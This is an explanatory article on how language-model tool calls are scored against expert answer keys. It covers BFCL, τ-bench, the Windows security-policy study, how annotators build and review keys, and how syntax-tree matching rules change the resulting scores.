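# Evaluating sequences of tool calls written by language models against expert answer keys

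## What is being measured when a model writes tool calls

A large language model produces text, so it cannot look up a bank balance or cancel an order on its own. Developers make such actions possible by connecting the model to an API (application programming interface), a set of functions that one program offers to others. The model then writes requests to run those functions, known as tool calls or API calls. Assistants that rebook flights or handle refunds often make many tool calls in a row, and people who want to rely on them need to know how often the calls are right. Evaluators usually measure this by giving the model a set of tasks and comparing its calls, or their effects, with answers that experts prepared in advance.

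### Tool calls and call sequences

A tool call consists of a function name and parameters, which are the values the function needs. Running the function produces a returned value. The developer tells the model beforehand which functions exist, what each one does and which parameters it takes. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the model has access to a function `get_weather` with a parameter `location`. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a call to `get_weather` with Paris as the location. The developer's application, not the model, runs the function, obtains a temperature of 25 degrees and passes it back. The model then either answers the user or writes another call. A single response may contain no calls, one, or several.

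Many tasks need a call sequence, the ordered list of tool calls that a model makes for one task. A short example comes from Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, older documentation for the company's Claude models. The user wants the current share price of General Motors. The price function needs a ticker symbol, the short code under which a share trades, so the model makes two calls:

1. `get_ticker_symbol("General Motors")`, which returns `GM`
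2. `get_current_stock_price("GM")`, which returns `38.50`

The price call needs the value returned by the ticker call, so it must come second. If the user had also asked about Ford, the two ticker look-ups could have run in either order or at the same time, because neither uses the other's output. Longer tasks combine dependent and independent calls. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives an example with four calls: two are independent, a third uses the outputs of both, and the last uses the output of the third.

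### The answer key

A function can run without any error message on a call that is wrong. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a page from a public collection of model tests, reproduces a task that shows how this happens. The task belongs to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A user describes a game in which a die lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function for this, and the correct call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A model that mixed up success and failure and passed `p=0.4` would get back about 0.075 instead of about 0.0013. Nothing in the returned value would give the mistake away. (If anything, the wrong number looks more believable.)

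The scoring program compares the call with an answer key, which many papers call the ground truth. The key records what the evaluators consider correct for a task. It can be a list of calls, known as a reference sequence, a description of the state in which the system should end up, or both. The people who write or review the key, called annotators, do so once, and a program can then score any number of models against it. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) say they accept slow, careful annotation of each task in exchange for fast scoring without human judges.

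The trade-off is worthwhile only if the key is correct and allows every acceptable way of doing the task. In the share-price example, a model that learned in training that General Motors trades as GM can skip the ticker look-up, call the price function directly and give the user the correct price. Compared with the two-call sequence, its answer is missing a call. Whether it should lose points for that depends on what the evaluator wanted to know.

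### Three questions behind a score

An evaluator may want to know whether the model chose the right functions, called them correctly, or accomplished the task. The model that skipped the ticker look-up fails on choice of functions if the key demands both calls, but it made its one call correctly and accomplished the task.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives formulas for function choice and correct calling. Tool selection accuracy is the share of steps, across all tasks, at which the model called the function named in the key. Argument correctness is the share of the model's calls whose parameters have both the required form and the right meaning. The survey measures the share of calls that ran successfully separately. The die example shows why this is necessary, since the call with `p=0.4` uses the right function, has parameters of the right type and runs successfully, but is still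 wrong.

These measures pool individual steps, so they can be high even when many whole tasks fail. If a model gets each call right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get every call right in only about 60% of tasks that need ten calls. Some benchmarks therefore score at both levels. According to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), ACEBench's score for a turn of the conversation gives credit only when every call in that turn is correct.

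Choosing the right functions includes recognizing when to call none. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, points to the When2Call benchmark, which tests whether a model can decide between making a call, asking the user a follow-up question and doing neither. Asking is often right when the request leaves out a value that the function requires. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that a model may guess the value instead. For example, if the user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, the model may call the weather function for New York. That call is well formed and uses a sensible function, even though the model guessed the location.

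Checking only whether the model accomplished the task gives little idea of what went wrong. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, notes that a model that never calls a function it needs can get a similar final-answer score to one that calls it but ignores the result. Soni's test contains 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine. Some tasks depend on returned values that a model would not guess, while control tasks offer the same functions but need no call. On the control tasks, two models of about the same size, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, differed by 89 percentage points in accuracy. The Llama models tended to make a call whether or not the task needed one. Soni assigned the failure labels by combining a rule-based program with votes from two language models, so the labels contain some errors, but those are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

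### Calls written in one go and calls made step by step

A model can write its whole call sequence before any function runs if it has a way to refer to values that do not exist yet. NESTFUL, a benchmark of more than 1,800 such tasks, gives each call's output a variable name. In an example from *NESTFUL* (2024), the model writes a call to `rectangle_area`, then a call to `multiply` that uses a reference to the first result in place of a number. In the share-price task, the price call would likewise contain a placeholder for whatever the ticker call returns. The evaluator receives a finished plan, which a program can compare with the key line by line or run to check its answer.

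Developers already use a version of this. With OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes a short program that makes several calls and processes the intermediate results. Some of the disadvantage of deciding early remains, because a running program cannot search for more functions, so the model has to load any it may need before the program starts.

In an interactive run, the model receives the result of each call before it writes the next. Yao and colleagues give the example of an airline customer who wants to change a flight. The model looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules do not allow customers to change. The rules do allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the customer booked 21 hours earlier, so the model offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The customer decides only to cancel, and the model makes the cancellation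 call. The model could not have written this sequence at the start, because the cancellation call depended on the booking record and on the customer's change of mind.

Interactive runs are harder to score. Two correct runs may contain different calls, since one model may look up the customer's profile first and another may go directly to the reservation. A model can also make a bad call, read the error message and correct the mistake, which is why *AI Agent Systems* proposes a separate measure of how often a model recovers after a tool fails. Evaluators also can't assume that a model that writes good single calls will manage a long run. According to *Agent-Reflex*, a model can score near the maximum on BFCL's older single-turn tasks and still fail the multi-turn ones.

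### Explicit requests and policies

"Cancel order 12" specifies the call almost completely. The model has to find the cancellation function and fill in the number. The die question is slightly harder because the model must recognise "exactly five sixes" as `k=5`, but everything it needs is in the request.

A policy is a written set of rules or aims that the calls must carry out or respect, and the model has to interpret it to know which calls are right. In one of the retail tasks from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The shop's policy allows a customer to return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the model cannot do both, though someone who saw only the customer's request might well have written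 an answer key with two calls. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The answer key therefore contains a single call that changes the database, the return of the water bottle, and it also requires the model to tell the customer both sums.

Software can enforce part of a policy. In the same benchmark, a call returns an error if its payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules have no such check. For example, the airline's baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, and the model must work out how many bags the customer has to pay for and enter that number.

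Finding the relevant rule can also be part of the task. The banking tasks in *𝜏³-Bench*, from τ-bench's developer Sierra, come with 698 internal documents. A task requires an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. To settle a disputed card payment, the model may have to find the dispute policy, infer the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. When Sierra released the tasks in March 2026, the best model it tested, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of them. Success rose only to 40% when Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, so difficulty finding documents explains only some of the failures. The figures do not distinguish failures to understand a document from wrong calls made after understanding it.

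A policy can specify the calls less directly than any of these. A security policy for Windows computers may state an aim without specifying which settings, and therefore which functions, achieve it. The annotators must also choose the settings and functions when they write the key, so if the model chooses differently, a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model was wrong.

### BFCL, τ-bench and their versions

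Two families of benchmarks recur throughout this field. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether models can turn requests into correct calls across a large and varied collection of functions. It scores many of its tasks by syntax-tree (AST) matching, in which a program splits the call into function name and parameters and compares each part with the key, without running the function. τ-bench puts the model in the role of a customer-service agent with a policy to follow, a database to work on and a second language model playing the customer. Its scoring program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one the annotators expected.

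BFCL and τ-bench have both changed a good deal since 2024. The BFCL dates below come from G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's repository, and the dates for the later τ-bench versions come from Sierra.

| Version | Released | What it contained or added |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL V1 | February 2024 | Single-turn tasks curated by experts |
| BFCL V2 | August 2024 | Data contributed by companies and open-source users |
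| BFCL V3 | September 2024 | Tasks with several turns and several steps |
| BFCL V4 | July 2025 | Web search, memory, and sensitivity to the format of calls |
| τ-bench | June 2024 | 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks |
| τ²-bench | June 2025 | A telecom domain in which the simulated customer can also make tool calls |
| τ³-bench | March 2026 | The banking domain, spoken conversations, and corrections to older tasks |

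BFCL V4 and τ³-bench are the current versions of the two benchmarks. *Agent-Reflex*, from October 2026, still reports results on V4. Gorilla's software package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists a March 2026 release and no benchmark version after V4. τ³-bench has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench*. Its maintainers have marked the original τ-bench repository as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

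A score is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark version. τ³-bench corrected some of the older answer keys, so an airline result from 2024 and one from late 2026 may have been graded against different answers. The set-up can also matter within a version. Inspect Evals' *Tau2* includes the banking tasks but gives models a different way of searching the documents from the one used for the public leaderboard, and its documentation warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

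## How experts write an answer key

Annotators usually begin by collecting tasks and discarding any that cannot be done with the available functions. They split each remaining task into steps, choose functions for each step, fill in the parameters, put the calls in order and check the result. When a task comes from a written policy, nearly all of this work involves judgment, as a small study of Windows security illustrates.

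In *On Automating Security Policies with Contemporary LLMs*, Fernández Saura, Jayaram and colleagues (2025) wrote their own answer key to test whether language models can turn written advice on countering cyberattacks into calls to the Windows API, the functions through which programs control the operating system.

### Selecting policies and splitting them into tasks

The policies came from MITRE, an American non-profit that publishes thousands of entries on cyber threats in a standard format called STIX. The researchers considered only countermeasures for Windows, partly because good descriptions of its functions are available. They drew ten policies at random and dropped four that called for human work, such as issuing new security badges or removing equipment and locking it away.

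The random draw kept the experts from picking policies that looked easy, but they still used judgment in deciding which ones to exclude. A policy that requires new badges might also require disabling old user accounts, which software can do. Another expert could have kept that part, or kept the whole policy and recorded "no call" as the correct answer for the badges. The results therefore apply only to policies that software can carry out from start to finish, which leaves out four of the ten drawn.

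The researchers rewrote the remaining six policies as 14 tasks in plain English, each of which they could translate into calls. In their paper's example, an instruction to isolate compromised parts of a network becomes three tasks: identify the active connections, disable certain network interfaces and update the firewall rules. Someone else might leave the interfaces running and rely on the firewall, or treat finding the connections as part of updating the rules. The way a policy is split also affects the scores, because the researchers appear to have averaged over tasks. A policy split into four tasks would then count four times as much as a policy left whole.

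### Choosing the calls

For each task, the researchers selected the calls they considered most appropriate, based on their understanding of the policy's aims and on Microsoft's documentation. They had many functions to choose from, and later collected 2,637 function descriptions from Microsoft's website for the models to use.

Their paper gives the keys for two of the 14 tasks. One consists of `NtQuerySystemInformation`, `GetLogicalDriveStrings` and `QueryDosDevice`, which a program can use to list what is running on a computer and work out where the files are on disk. A model working without documentation proposed five functions, beginning with `CreateToolhelp32Snapshot`, that take a snapshot of the running programs, go through them one by one and look up the file behind each. The paper doesn't give the wording of the task, so it's hard to be sure that both sequences satisfy it, but they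 look like two ways of getting much the same information. The model's sequence has no function in common with the key and got no credit.

The other printed key is for a task involving the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The calls open a section of the registry, go through its subsections and values, delete a value and close the section. The model without documentation differed from the key only in using `RegQueryValueEx`, which normally reads a value whose name the caller already knows, instead of `RegEnumValue`, which goes through the values in turn. An expert with a particular setting in mind could easily have written the model's version.

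Neither printed key contains parameters. The registry example does not record which setting to delete, so a program that compared only function names would accept a sequence that deleted the wrong setting.

The researchers describe the key as a sequence, and some of its order follows from how the functions work. A program has to open a section of the registry before it can delete anything there. In the first example, though, `GetLogicalDriveStrings` does not need anything from `NtQuerySystemInformation`, so another expert could have listed those two in the opposite order. The order did not affect the scores, because the study's formulas for precision and recall count correct calls regardless of order.

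### The experiment and its results

The system first used Llama-3-70b, an open language model from Meta, to split each policy into tasks. A second model then wrote the calls for each task. For this second step, the researchers compared Llama-3-70b, the smaller Llama-3-8b, and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7b. They had also tried the two smaller models for the splitting, but found them much less accurate. The paper does not explain how the researchers matched Llama's tasks to their own 14 when the two lists differed.

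Each of the three models wrote calls under two conditions. In one, a search program found the function descriptions most similar to the task and gave them to the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the other, the model had only the task and what it had learned in training.

With the documentation, F1 rose by about 22 percentage points on average. Llama-3-70b gained the most, 37 points, so the other two gained about 15 on average. The smaller models with documentation matched or beat Llama-3-70b without it. The researchers had also predicted that models without documentation would struggle to find the right calls. They rejected this hypothesis because such models did reasonably well on certain tasks. That may be because their training data included material on the Windows API.

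Documentation plausibly helps, but the answer key may make it look more helpful than it is. The researchers used the key to decide how many descriptions to retrieve for each task, so that the model's shortlist always included every function they had chosen. A model without documentation was more likely to take a different route, as in the example with the running programs. Where that route was also valid, the comparison overstated the benefit of documentation. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

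Fernández Saura and colleagues call their key manually verified, but the only check they describe is that every function in it appeared in the documentation they had collected. This ensured that the models could find the functions, but it could not show whether the calls carried out the policy. The researchers do not report using an independent second annotator, measuring agreement between annotators, or running the calls on a Windows computer. Having a second expert write calls for the same 14 tasks without seeing the first set would have shown how many of the choices were personal. Running the calls could have revealed sequences that fail or have no effect, though the researchers would first have had to decide on the parameters.

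### τ-bench: writing the policy as well as the key

The Windows researchers had to interpret MITRE's existing policies as they stood. Yao and colleagues wrote their own policies for τ-bench and could change a rule if it caused trouble. They first designed a database, a set of functions and a policy for a shop and for an airline, keeping all three as simple as they could. GPT-4 then wrote code to fill the databases, and the researchers fixed minor bugs in it. The shop's database had 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. They wrote the tasks only after this.

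Each task gives the simulated customer an instruction that the model being tested cannot see. As in the water-bottle task, the key lists only the calls that change the database, plus any facts the model must tell the customer. The annotators therefore did not have to decide which look-ups a competent agent would make.

The annotators had to make sure that each task had only one correct final database. If the instruction does not mention how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and at least one of those runs will end with the wrong database even if the model makes no mistakes. The annotators looked for such gaps by running GPT-4 Turbo on a draft, reading the conversation, rewriting the instruction and trying again until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than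 40 times and looked closely at those on which the model rarely or never succeeded. They could also copy the model's calls from these runs into the key and correct them, which was easier than writing the calls from scratch.

A few faults still got through. The researchers ran GPT-4o once on every retail task and traced four of its 40 failures to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. Because they examined only the failures, they could not have found a task that the model passed by making the same mistake as the annotators.

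Refining tasks with a single model also introduces a bias, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The annotators had a reason to rewrite an instruction if GPT-4 Turbo misread it, but they were less likely to fix wording that would confuse only some other model.

The researchers wrote the shop's policy themselves, which made the answer key less open to dispute but the tasks less like real work. For example, customers can change or cancel a pending order only once, a restriction the researchers say simplified the design of tasks and functions. MITRE, by contrast, had no reason to make its policies convenient for annotators.

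### BFCL: curated and contributed functions

Most of BFCL's single-turn tasks have no policy to interpret. Their variety comes from the functions that Patil and colleagues gathered and the requests that go with them. The benchmark labels the expert-curated part "Non-Live" and the user-contributed part "Live". *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reported just over 1,700 tasks in the benchmark in July 2024, before the user-contributed part came out.

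The curated tasks cover Python, Java and JavaScript, according to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026). They come in four types:

- one function is available and the model must call it correctly
- several functions are available and one is right
- the request needs several calls
- the request needs several calls and the model must also pick the right functions from a longer list

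The contributed tasks follow the same pattern. Both parts also include tasks where none of the functions is relevant, so the correct answer is to make no call.

This format removes several of the annotator's decisions. *GenesisFunc* (2026) reports two to four functions in the second type, so choosing among them is much easier than choosing among 2,637. The annotator mostly has to decide on the parameters. For some tasks the developers could also run the call, because they had written working Python functions by hand. Some of these functions imitate public web services, such as weather reports, and others do calculations, such as fitting a line to data.

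The contributed functions come from people outside the project, so they are likely to include cases the experts would not have thought of. But the annotator preparing the key has to work from a description someone else wrote, perhaps with a particular company's system in mind. If the description is vague about what a parameter means, the annotator has to guess, just as the model does.

The multi-turn tasks are closer to τ-bench's. The model works in a simulated environment, such as a file system or a support-ticket service, while a scripted user makes a series of requests. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes this part of BFCL as 200 human-curated sequences, typically with three to ten turns each. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, count 800 tasks in four categories of 200. The two figures are consistent because the categories are variations on the same scenarios. One is the basic version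 and another has a long context. In the other two, the developers removed something the model needs at one point in the conversation, either a value from the user's request or a function from the list.

The keys for the last two categories need very little new work. The annotator leaves the key empty for the incomplete turn, since the model should ask for what is missing, and moves the original calls to the next turn, when the user supplies it. Liu and Han checked this by comparing the tasks with their basic versions. They set aside 20 of the 400 tasks, mostly because the keys were faulty. In 365 of the remaining 380, the calls were identical once the empty turn was removed, and so was the conversation up to that turn.

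Copying keys like this produces many tasks from a little annotation, but a wrong call in a basic task can reappear in its variants. Removing information can also introduce new faults. In one task, the developers removed a user ID although the user was already logged in under it, so the model had nothing to ask. Liu and Han examined by hand the 231 pairs in which the withheld call would have changed the environment, and found eight faults of this general kind.

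### Getting other people to check

The most direct way to check a key is to give it to someone who did not write it. *AsyncTool* (2026) prints the instructions its annotators followed. They received a task, the available functions and a proposed call sequence, and had to decide whether the sequence solved the task. They had to check that each call was valid, that no call used information the model had not yet obtained, and that no call needed by a later one was missing.

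Some projects test the reviewers first. For *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), candidates labelled 20 queries that experts had already labelled, and only those who got at least 90% right could take part. At least two people then reviewed each query independently. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was lower, at 0.61, on whether queries were specific enough for the functions they were meant to use. Experts settled the disagreements. Reviewers who had passed the same test still disagreed about the same text, so some disagreement seems unavoidable even under good conditions.

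Reviewers may check only a sample of a large key. In *PluginEval* (2026), three people examined 300 of the 3,000 entries. They judged whether the task needed a call and, if so, whether the key had the right function and parameters. Each found between 96% and 97% of the entries valid. If the sample is typical, about 100 entries in the full set are wrong, which is enough to matter when two models' scores differ by only a few points.

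A language model can also help find errors in a key. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes how researchers noticed wrong function calls and parameter values in the key for ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversational tasks they wanted to use. In each of several rounds, GPT-5 read every conversation, flagged key entries it considered wrong and suggested corrections. A human reviewer could accept a suggestion, reject it or set the entry aside for manual editing. This is much quicker than having a person read everything, but the reviewer responds to what GPT-5 flags, so errors that GPT-5 misses can remain in the key.

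All these reviewers started from an existing answer. A reviewer will approve a valid sequence even if she would have written a different one. A figure like *PluginEval*'s 96% therefore means that most of the recorded answers are acceptable, but the key may still omit other acceptable answers. The Windows key could have passed such a review without anyone noticing another way to list the running programs. To find such omissions, a second expert would have to write the calls without seeing the first expert's version.

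An ordinary review takes a modest amount of time. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026), three experts judged model runs on 496 tasks from four benchmarks in a total of 89 hours, or about 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, reviewing all 3,000 entries in *PluginEval* would take around 540 hours, which explains the use of a sample. Tasks with a single call should go faster, though. The 14 Windows tasks would take about two and a half hours. Writing a second key from scratch would take longer because the expert would have to search Microsoft's documentation again for each task.

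## Deciding whether a single call matches: function names and parameters

A program has to decide whether the model's calls agree with the annotators' key. A plain text comparison would reject calls over harmless differences such as an extra space. Running both calls and comparing the results would avoid this, but it requires a working version of every function. *Switchcraft* ruled it out for most of its tasks, which involved thousands of functions, many of them private. Patil and colleagues present syntax-tree matching as easy to extend to thousands of functions, since the program only has to read the calls.

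### The steps of the comparison

BFCL's die question is short enough to work through by hand, although BFCL itself scores that task by running the call. The function description that Inspect Evals reproduces has three required parameters: `n` and `k`, which must be whole numbers, and `p`, which can be a decimal. For syntax-tree matching, the key holds a list of accepted values for each parameter. Here each list has one entry: 20, 5 and 0.6. The program then goes through these steps:

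1. Split the model's text into a function name and named parameters. If this fails, so does the answer.
2. Compare the function name with the one in the key.
3. Check that every required parameter is present and that the model has not added any that the key lacks.
4. Check that each value has the right type.
5. Look for each value in the list of accepted values.
6. If the model left out an optional parameter, check that the key allows this. In BFCL's own keys, an empty string among the accepted values means that it does.

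The call `calc_binomial_probability(p=0.6, n=20, k=5)` passes because its parameters are named, so their order doesn't matter. With `p="60%"`, the call fails at step 4 because the value is text. With `p=0.4`, it fails at step 5.

Matching should also allow for small differences in function names. Some companies' interfaces don't allow full stops in function names, so a model that has to call `math.factorial` may write `math_factorial`. BFCL's matcher accepts the underscore version.

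Step 1 can decide a score. DeepSeek-V3 failed one BFCL task because of an unmatched closing bracket, before the program had compared any values. When Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks to a common set-up in *UniACE*, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a group of database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. They attributed most of the gain to replacing a text format that had caused parsing failures with a structured way of making calls. The model probably understood the databases better than its original score suggested.

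### Several calls in one answer

In the BFCL task that DeepSeek-V3 failed because of a bracket, the model has to find the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland, Oregon. This requires three independent calls to the same function, in any order.

BFCL's matcher first checks that the answer contains the right number of calls. It then takes the first call in the key and goes through the model's calls until one matches. It sets that pair aside and repeats the search for the next call in the key. If any call in the key has no partner, the whole answer fails, a rule that *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes as all-or-nothing. A model that handles Chicago and Sacramento correctly but puts Portland in Washington gets no more credit than one that made no calls. This is reasonable if the user needs all three figures, though it hides how close the model came. (Precision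 and recall, which the next section covers, give partial credit.)

A program that keeps the first match it finds for each call in the answer key can occasionally reject a correct answer. Suppose a user wants two hotel rooms, one with a sea view and one with either a sea or a garden view, and the model books one sea-view room and one garden-view room. If the program starts with the flexible request and pairs it with the sea-view room, only the garden-view room is left for the request that requires a sea view, and the answer fails. The opposite pairing would have worked, so the program has to try other pairings before rejecting an answer.

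The check on the number of calls also causes failures. In another BFCL task, the user asked about two court cases. DeepSeek-V3 put both case numbers into a list in a single call and failed for making the wrong number of calls. If the function can search for several numbers at once, one call might well find the same records as two.

*Reasoning through Exploration* reports a more extreme case. OpenAI's o3 scored 88.5% on BFCL's curated tasks that required choosing one function from several, but 0% on those that required several calls. The most likely explanation is that o3 made its calls one at a time, so none of its answers contained enough of them. That would be a serious limitation in an application that needs all the calls at once, but it might not matter in one that returns each result before asking for the next call.

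### Valid calls that BFCL's matcher rejects

The main difficulty is deciding which values to accept, which depends on where the right value comes from. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, distinguish five cases. The model may copy a value from the visible conversation, take it from earlier material no longer in view, change its format, use a default from the function description, or infer it. Exact comparison works well for a copied order number. In the other cases, a correct value can easily differ from the one the annotators wrote.

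The *Switchcraft* researchers needed to score answers from several datasets and began with BFCL's matcher. They studied the calls it rejected and found the same problems again and again. These examples all come from GPT-5.3-chat:

| Problem | Answer key | Model's call | The researchers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of a list | `["mystery", "haunted house"]` | `["haunted house", "mystery"]` | Ignore the order |
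| Default left out | `limit=50, page=0` | `limit=50` | Accept the omission if the documented default equals the key's value |
| Format of a time | `1990-05-15T00:00:00Z` | `1990-05-15T00:00:00` | Convert both to a standard form |
| Wording | `15th June` | `15 June` | Tidy the text, then compare its meaning |
| Fields inside a parameter | Login details for two services | Identical | Check each field separately |
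| Lists inside a list | Three lists of numbers | Identical | Use the function description to interpret the outer list |
| List of records | A pupil's grades by course | The same records in another order | Ignore the order |

In two of these rows, the model's call was identical to the key and still failed. The login details failed because BFCL's matcher had no entry for parameters with named fields inside them, so it stopped with an error. The lists of numbers failed because BFCL stores accepted values in a list. When the correct value was itself three lists, the matcher treated them as three alternatives and accepted only one at a time.

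### Text, dates and units

Exact comparison suits a parameter with a few fixed choices, such as `Buy` and `Sell`. A set of accepted values can cover a few spellings, so the answer key for the sales-tax task could list both "Illinois" and "IL". Neither rule works well for the text of an email, because nobody can list every acceptable wording in advance.

Normalising text before comparing it reduces mismatches caused by superficial differences. *Switchcraft* reports that BFCL ignores capitalisation but otherwise requires the same characters, while the new matcher also normalises spaces and punctuation. But a matcher that deletes punctuation would treat "version 1.5" and "version 15" as the same.

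When the key's text contains more than one word, the new matcher can also fall back on similarity. A small language model called DistilBERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and the matcher accepts the pair if the lists' cosine similarity is at least 0.85, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The matcher doesn't use similarity for single words, so it cannot accept `Sell` in place of `Buy` on that basis. But "Let's meet at 3 pm" and "Let's meet at 5 pm" are similar sentences, and a fixed threshold may accept the wrong one. The researchers had already tried scoring calls with BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording, and dropped it because functionally wrong calls could score highly.

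Two date formats may also look equivalent but mean different things. In the table's birth-date example, the final `Z` stands for Coordinated Universal Time. The researchers treat the two timestamps as the same instant, but under the ISO 8601 standard a time without `Z` or an offset is a local time. The difference hardly matters for a date of birth, but for a phone call between London and New York, the same rule could accept a time that is wrong by several hours.

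Units are harder still because the program cannot determine from a number which unit was intended. In an example from *Reasoning through Exploration*, a user asks for the compound interest on $10,000 at 5%. The function description says the yearly interest rate should be a decimal number, but not whether 5% should be `5` or `0.05`. The model wrote `0.05`. In a BFCL mortgage task, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 4% as `4.0`, and the matcher rejected it, presumably because the key contained `0.04`. If the function expects a fraction, `4.0` means 400% and the rejection is correct. Accepting both values would let a serious mistake pass, so it is better to state the unit in the function description.

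### Values returned by earlier calls

Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to rent a car at Perth Airport. The search returns a long list of cars, and the next call needs the ID of one of them, `657356933`. If the test environment always returns the same list, the key can contain the ID and the program can check for an exact match. With a live service, the IDs or prices may have changed since the annotators wrote the key, in which case an exact comparison will reject a correct call.

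A model that writes all its calls in advance has to use a placeholder for the ID. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts placeholders in the answer key for such values and for text that has no single right answer, and leaves both out of the strict comparison. This avoids many false failures, but the program can no longer detect when the model refers to the wrong car or writes an email about the wrong subject.

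A stricter rule would check what the placeholder refers to. The program could require the car ID to come from the ID field of the search call's results. It would have to allow for models that label their intermediate results differently, and it would still need a way to check that the model chose the right car from the list.

### Defaults

If a user asks for the top 50 players, `limit=50` and `limit=50, page=0` should have the same effect if the software starts at page 0 by default. An annotator can mark `page` as optional in the answer key but may forget to. The *Switchcraft* matcher instead looks for the default in the function description. This saves annotation work, but if the description is out of date, the matcher will accept a call that returns the wrong page.

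The comparison also needs a rule for calls that include a default value the key omits. In the compound-interest example, the function has a parameter for how many times a year interest is added, with a default of 1. The user says that interest compounds yearly, so a model may reasonably write `compounds_per_year=1`. If the annotator had left this parameter out of the key, the call would fail under step 3, even though the function would have used the same value by default.

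Using a language model as the matcher does not solve this problem. Ma and colleagues tested seven models as judges on calls where the function description, which the judges could see, stated the default value. The judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation.

### Lists

*Reasoning through Exploration* confirms that BFCL's matcher requires lists to be in the same order as in the answer key. This is needlessly strict for search keywords but essential for some other lists. For example, to fit a line through the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 5), a model might pass the x-coordinates as `[1, 2, 3]` and the y-coordinates as `[2, 4, 5]`. Passing the y-coordinates as `[4, 2, 5]` would give different points and a different line.

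The *Switchcraft* matcher ignores order in every simple list, as long as each item appears the right number of times, so it would accept the wrong heights. Neither blanket rule is right for both cases. Both parameters are lists, so a program usually can't determine from the type alone whether order matters. The annotator or the function description has to specify it.

### How much the rules change the scores

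The *Switchcraft* researchers ran both matchers on the same answers from GPT-5.3-chat. Besides BFCL's single-turn tasks and ConFETTI, they used three large public collections of tool-calling examples:

| Dataset | Answers | Correct by BFCL's matcher | Correct by the new matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.0% | 53.2% |
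| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.7% | 86.5% |

BFCL's matcher did reasonably well on the benchmark it was built for. It rejected 67 answers that the new matcher accepted, and accepted six that the new one rejected. On the other datasets, its scores are a poor measure of the model's performance. The keys in those datasets were not written for BFCL's matcher, so they are unlikely to follow its conventions for alternatives and omitted defaults. Anyone reusing a matcher on a new dataset should read a sample of the rejected calls before trusting the score.

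Even the small difference on BFCL could affect a ranking. *Reasoning through Exploration* reports August 2025 results in which nine models scored between 86.35% and 88.50% on the curated single-turn tasks. A rule that lowered one of these scores by 2.6 points and left another unchanged could easily change the models' order.

The new scores are probably much closer to the truth, but some of the extra passes may be false, such as calls with lists in the wrong order. The *Switchcraft* researchers tested their matcher with small programmed checks, read random entries and asked a language model to judge the calls. The model's judgments are weak evidence, because the researchers had already rejected such judges for scoring answers, and the judges often passed calls with slightly wrong values.

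### CallNavi's structural and exact scores

A single pass-or-fail score does not show whether the model chose the wrong function or merely entered a wrong value. Song and colleagues use two scores to tell these errors apart in CallNavi, a set of 729 questions for chatbots in fields such as banking and aviation. The structural score requires the right functions and parameter names. The exact score also requires the right values, except where the answer key has a placeholder.

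In one question, a customer asks for the balance of account 987654. The correct answer calls `getAccountBalance` with `accountID` set to that number. A model that swaps the last two digits gets the point for structure but not the one for an exact match. A model that names the parameter `id` gets neither. The difference between the two scores is therefore the share of answers that are wrong only in their values. A model with 90% on structure and 60% on exact matching would make most of its errors in values, while one with 62% and 60% would make most of its errors in choosing functions or following their descriptions.

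Two details make CallNavi's scores more lenient than they appear. If an answer is not valid JSON, the data format CallNavi uses, a language model tries to repair it before the other checks. An application without this repair step would fail on the original answer. Also, in 85 of the questions, some parameters depend on the results of earlier calls, so even a perfect exact score leaves part of the answer unchecked.

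### What a comparison of names misses

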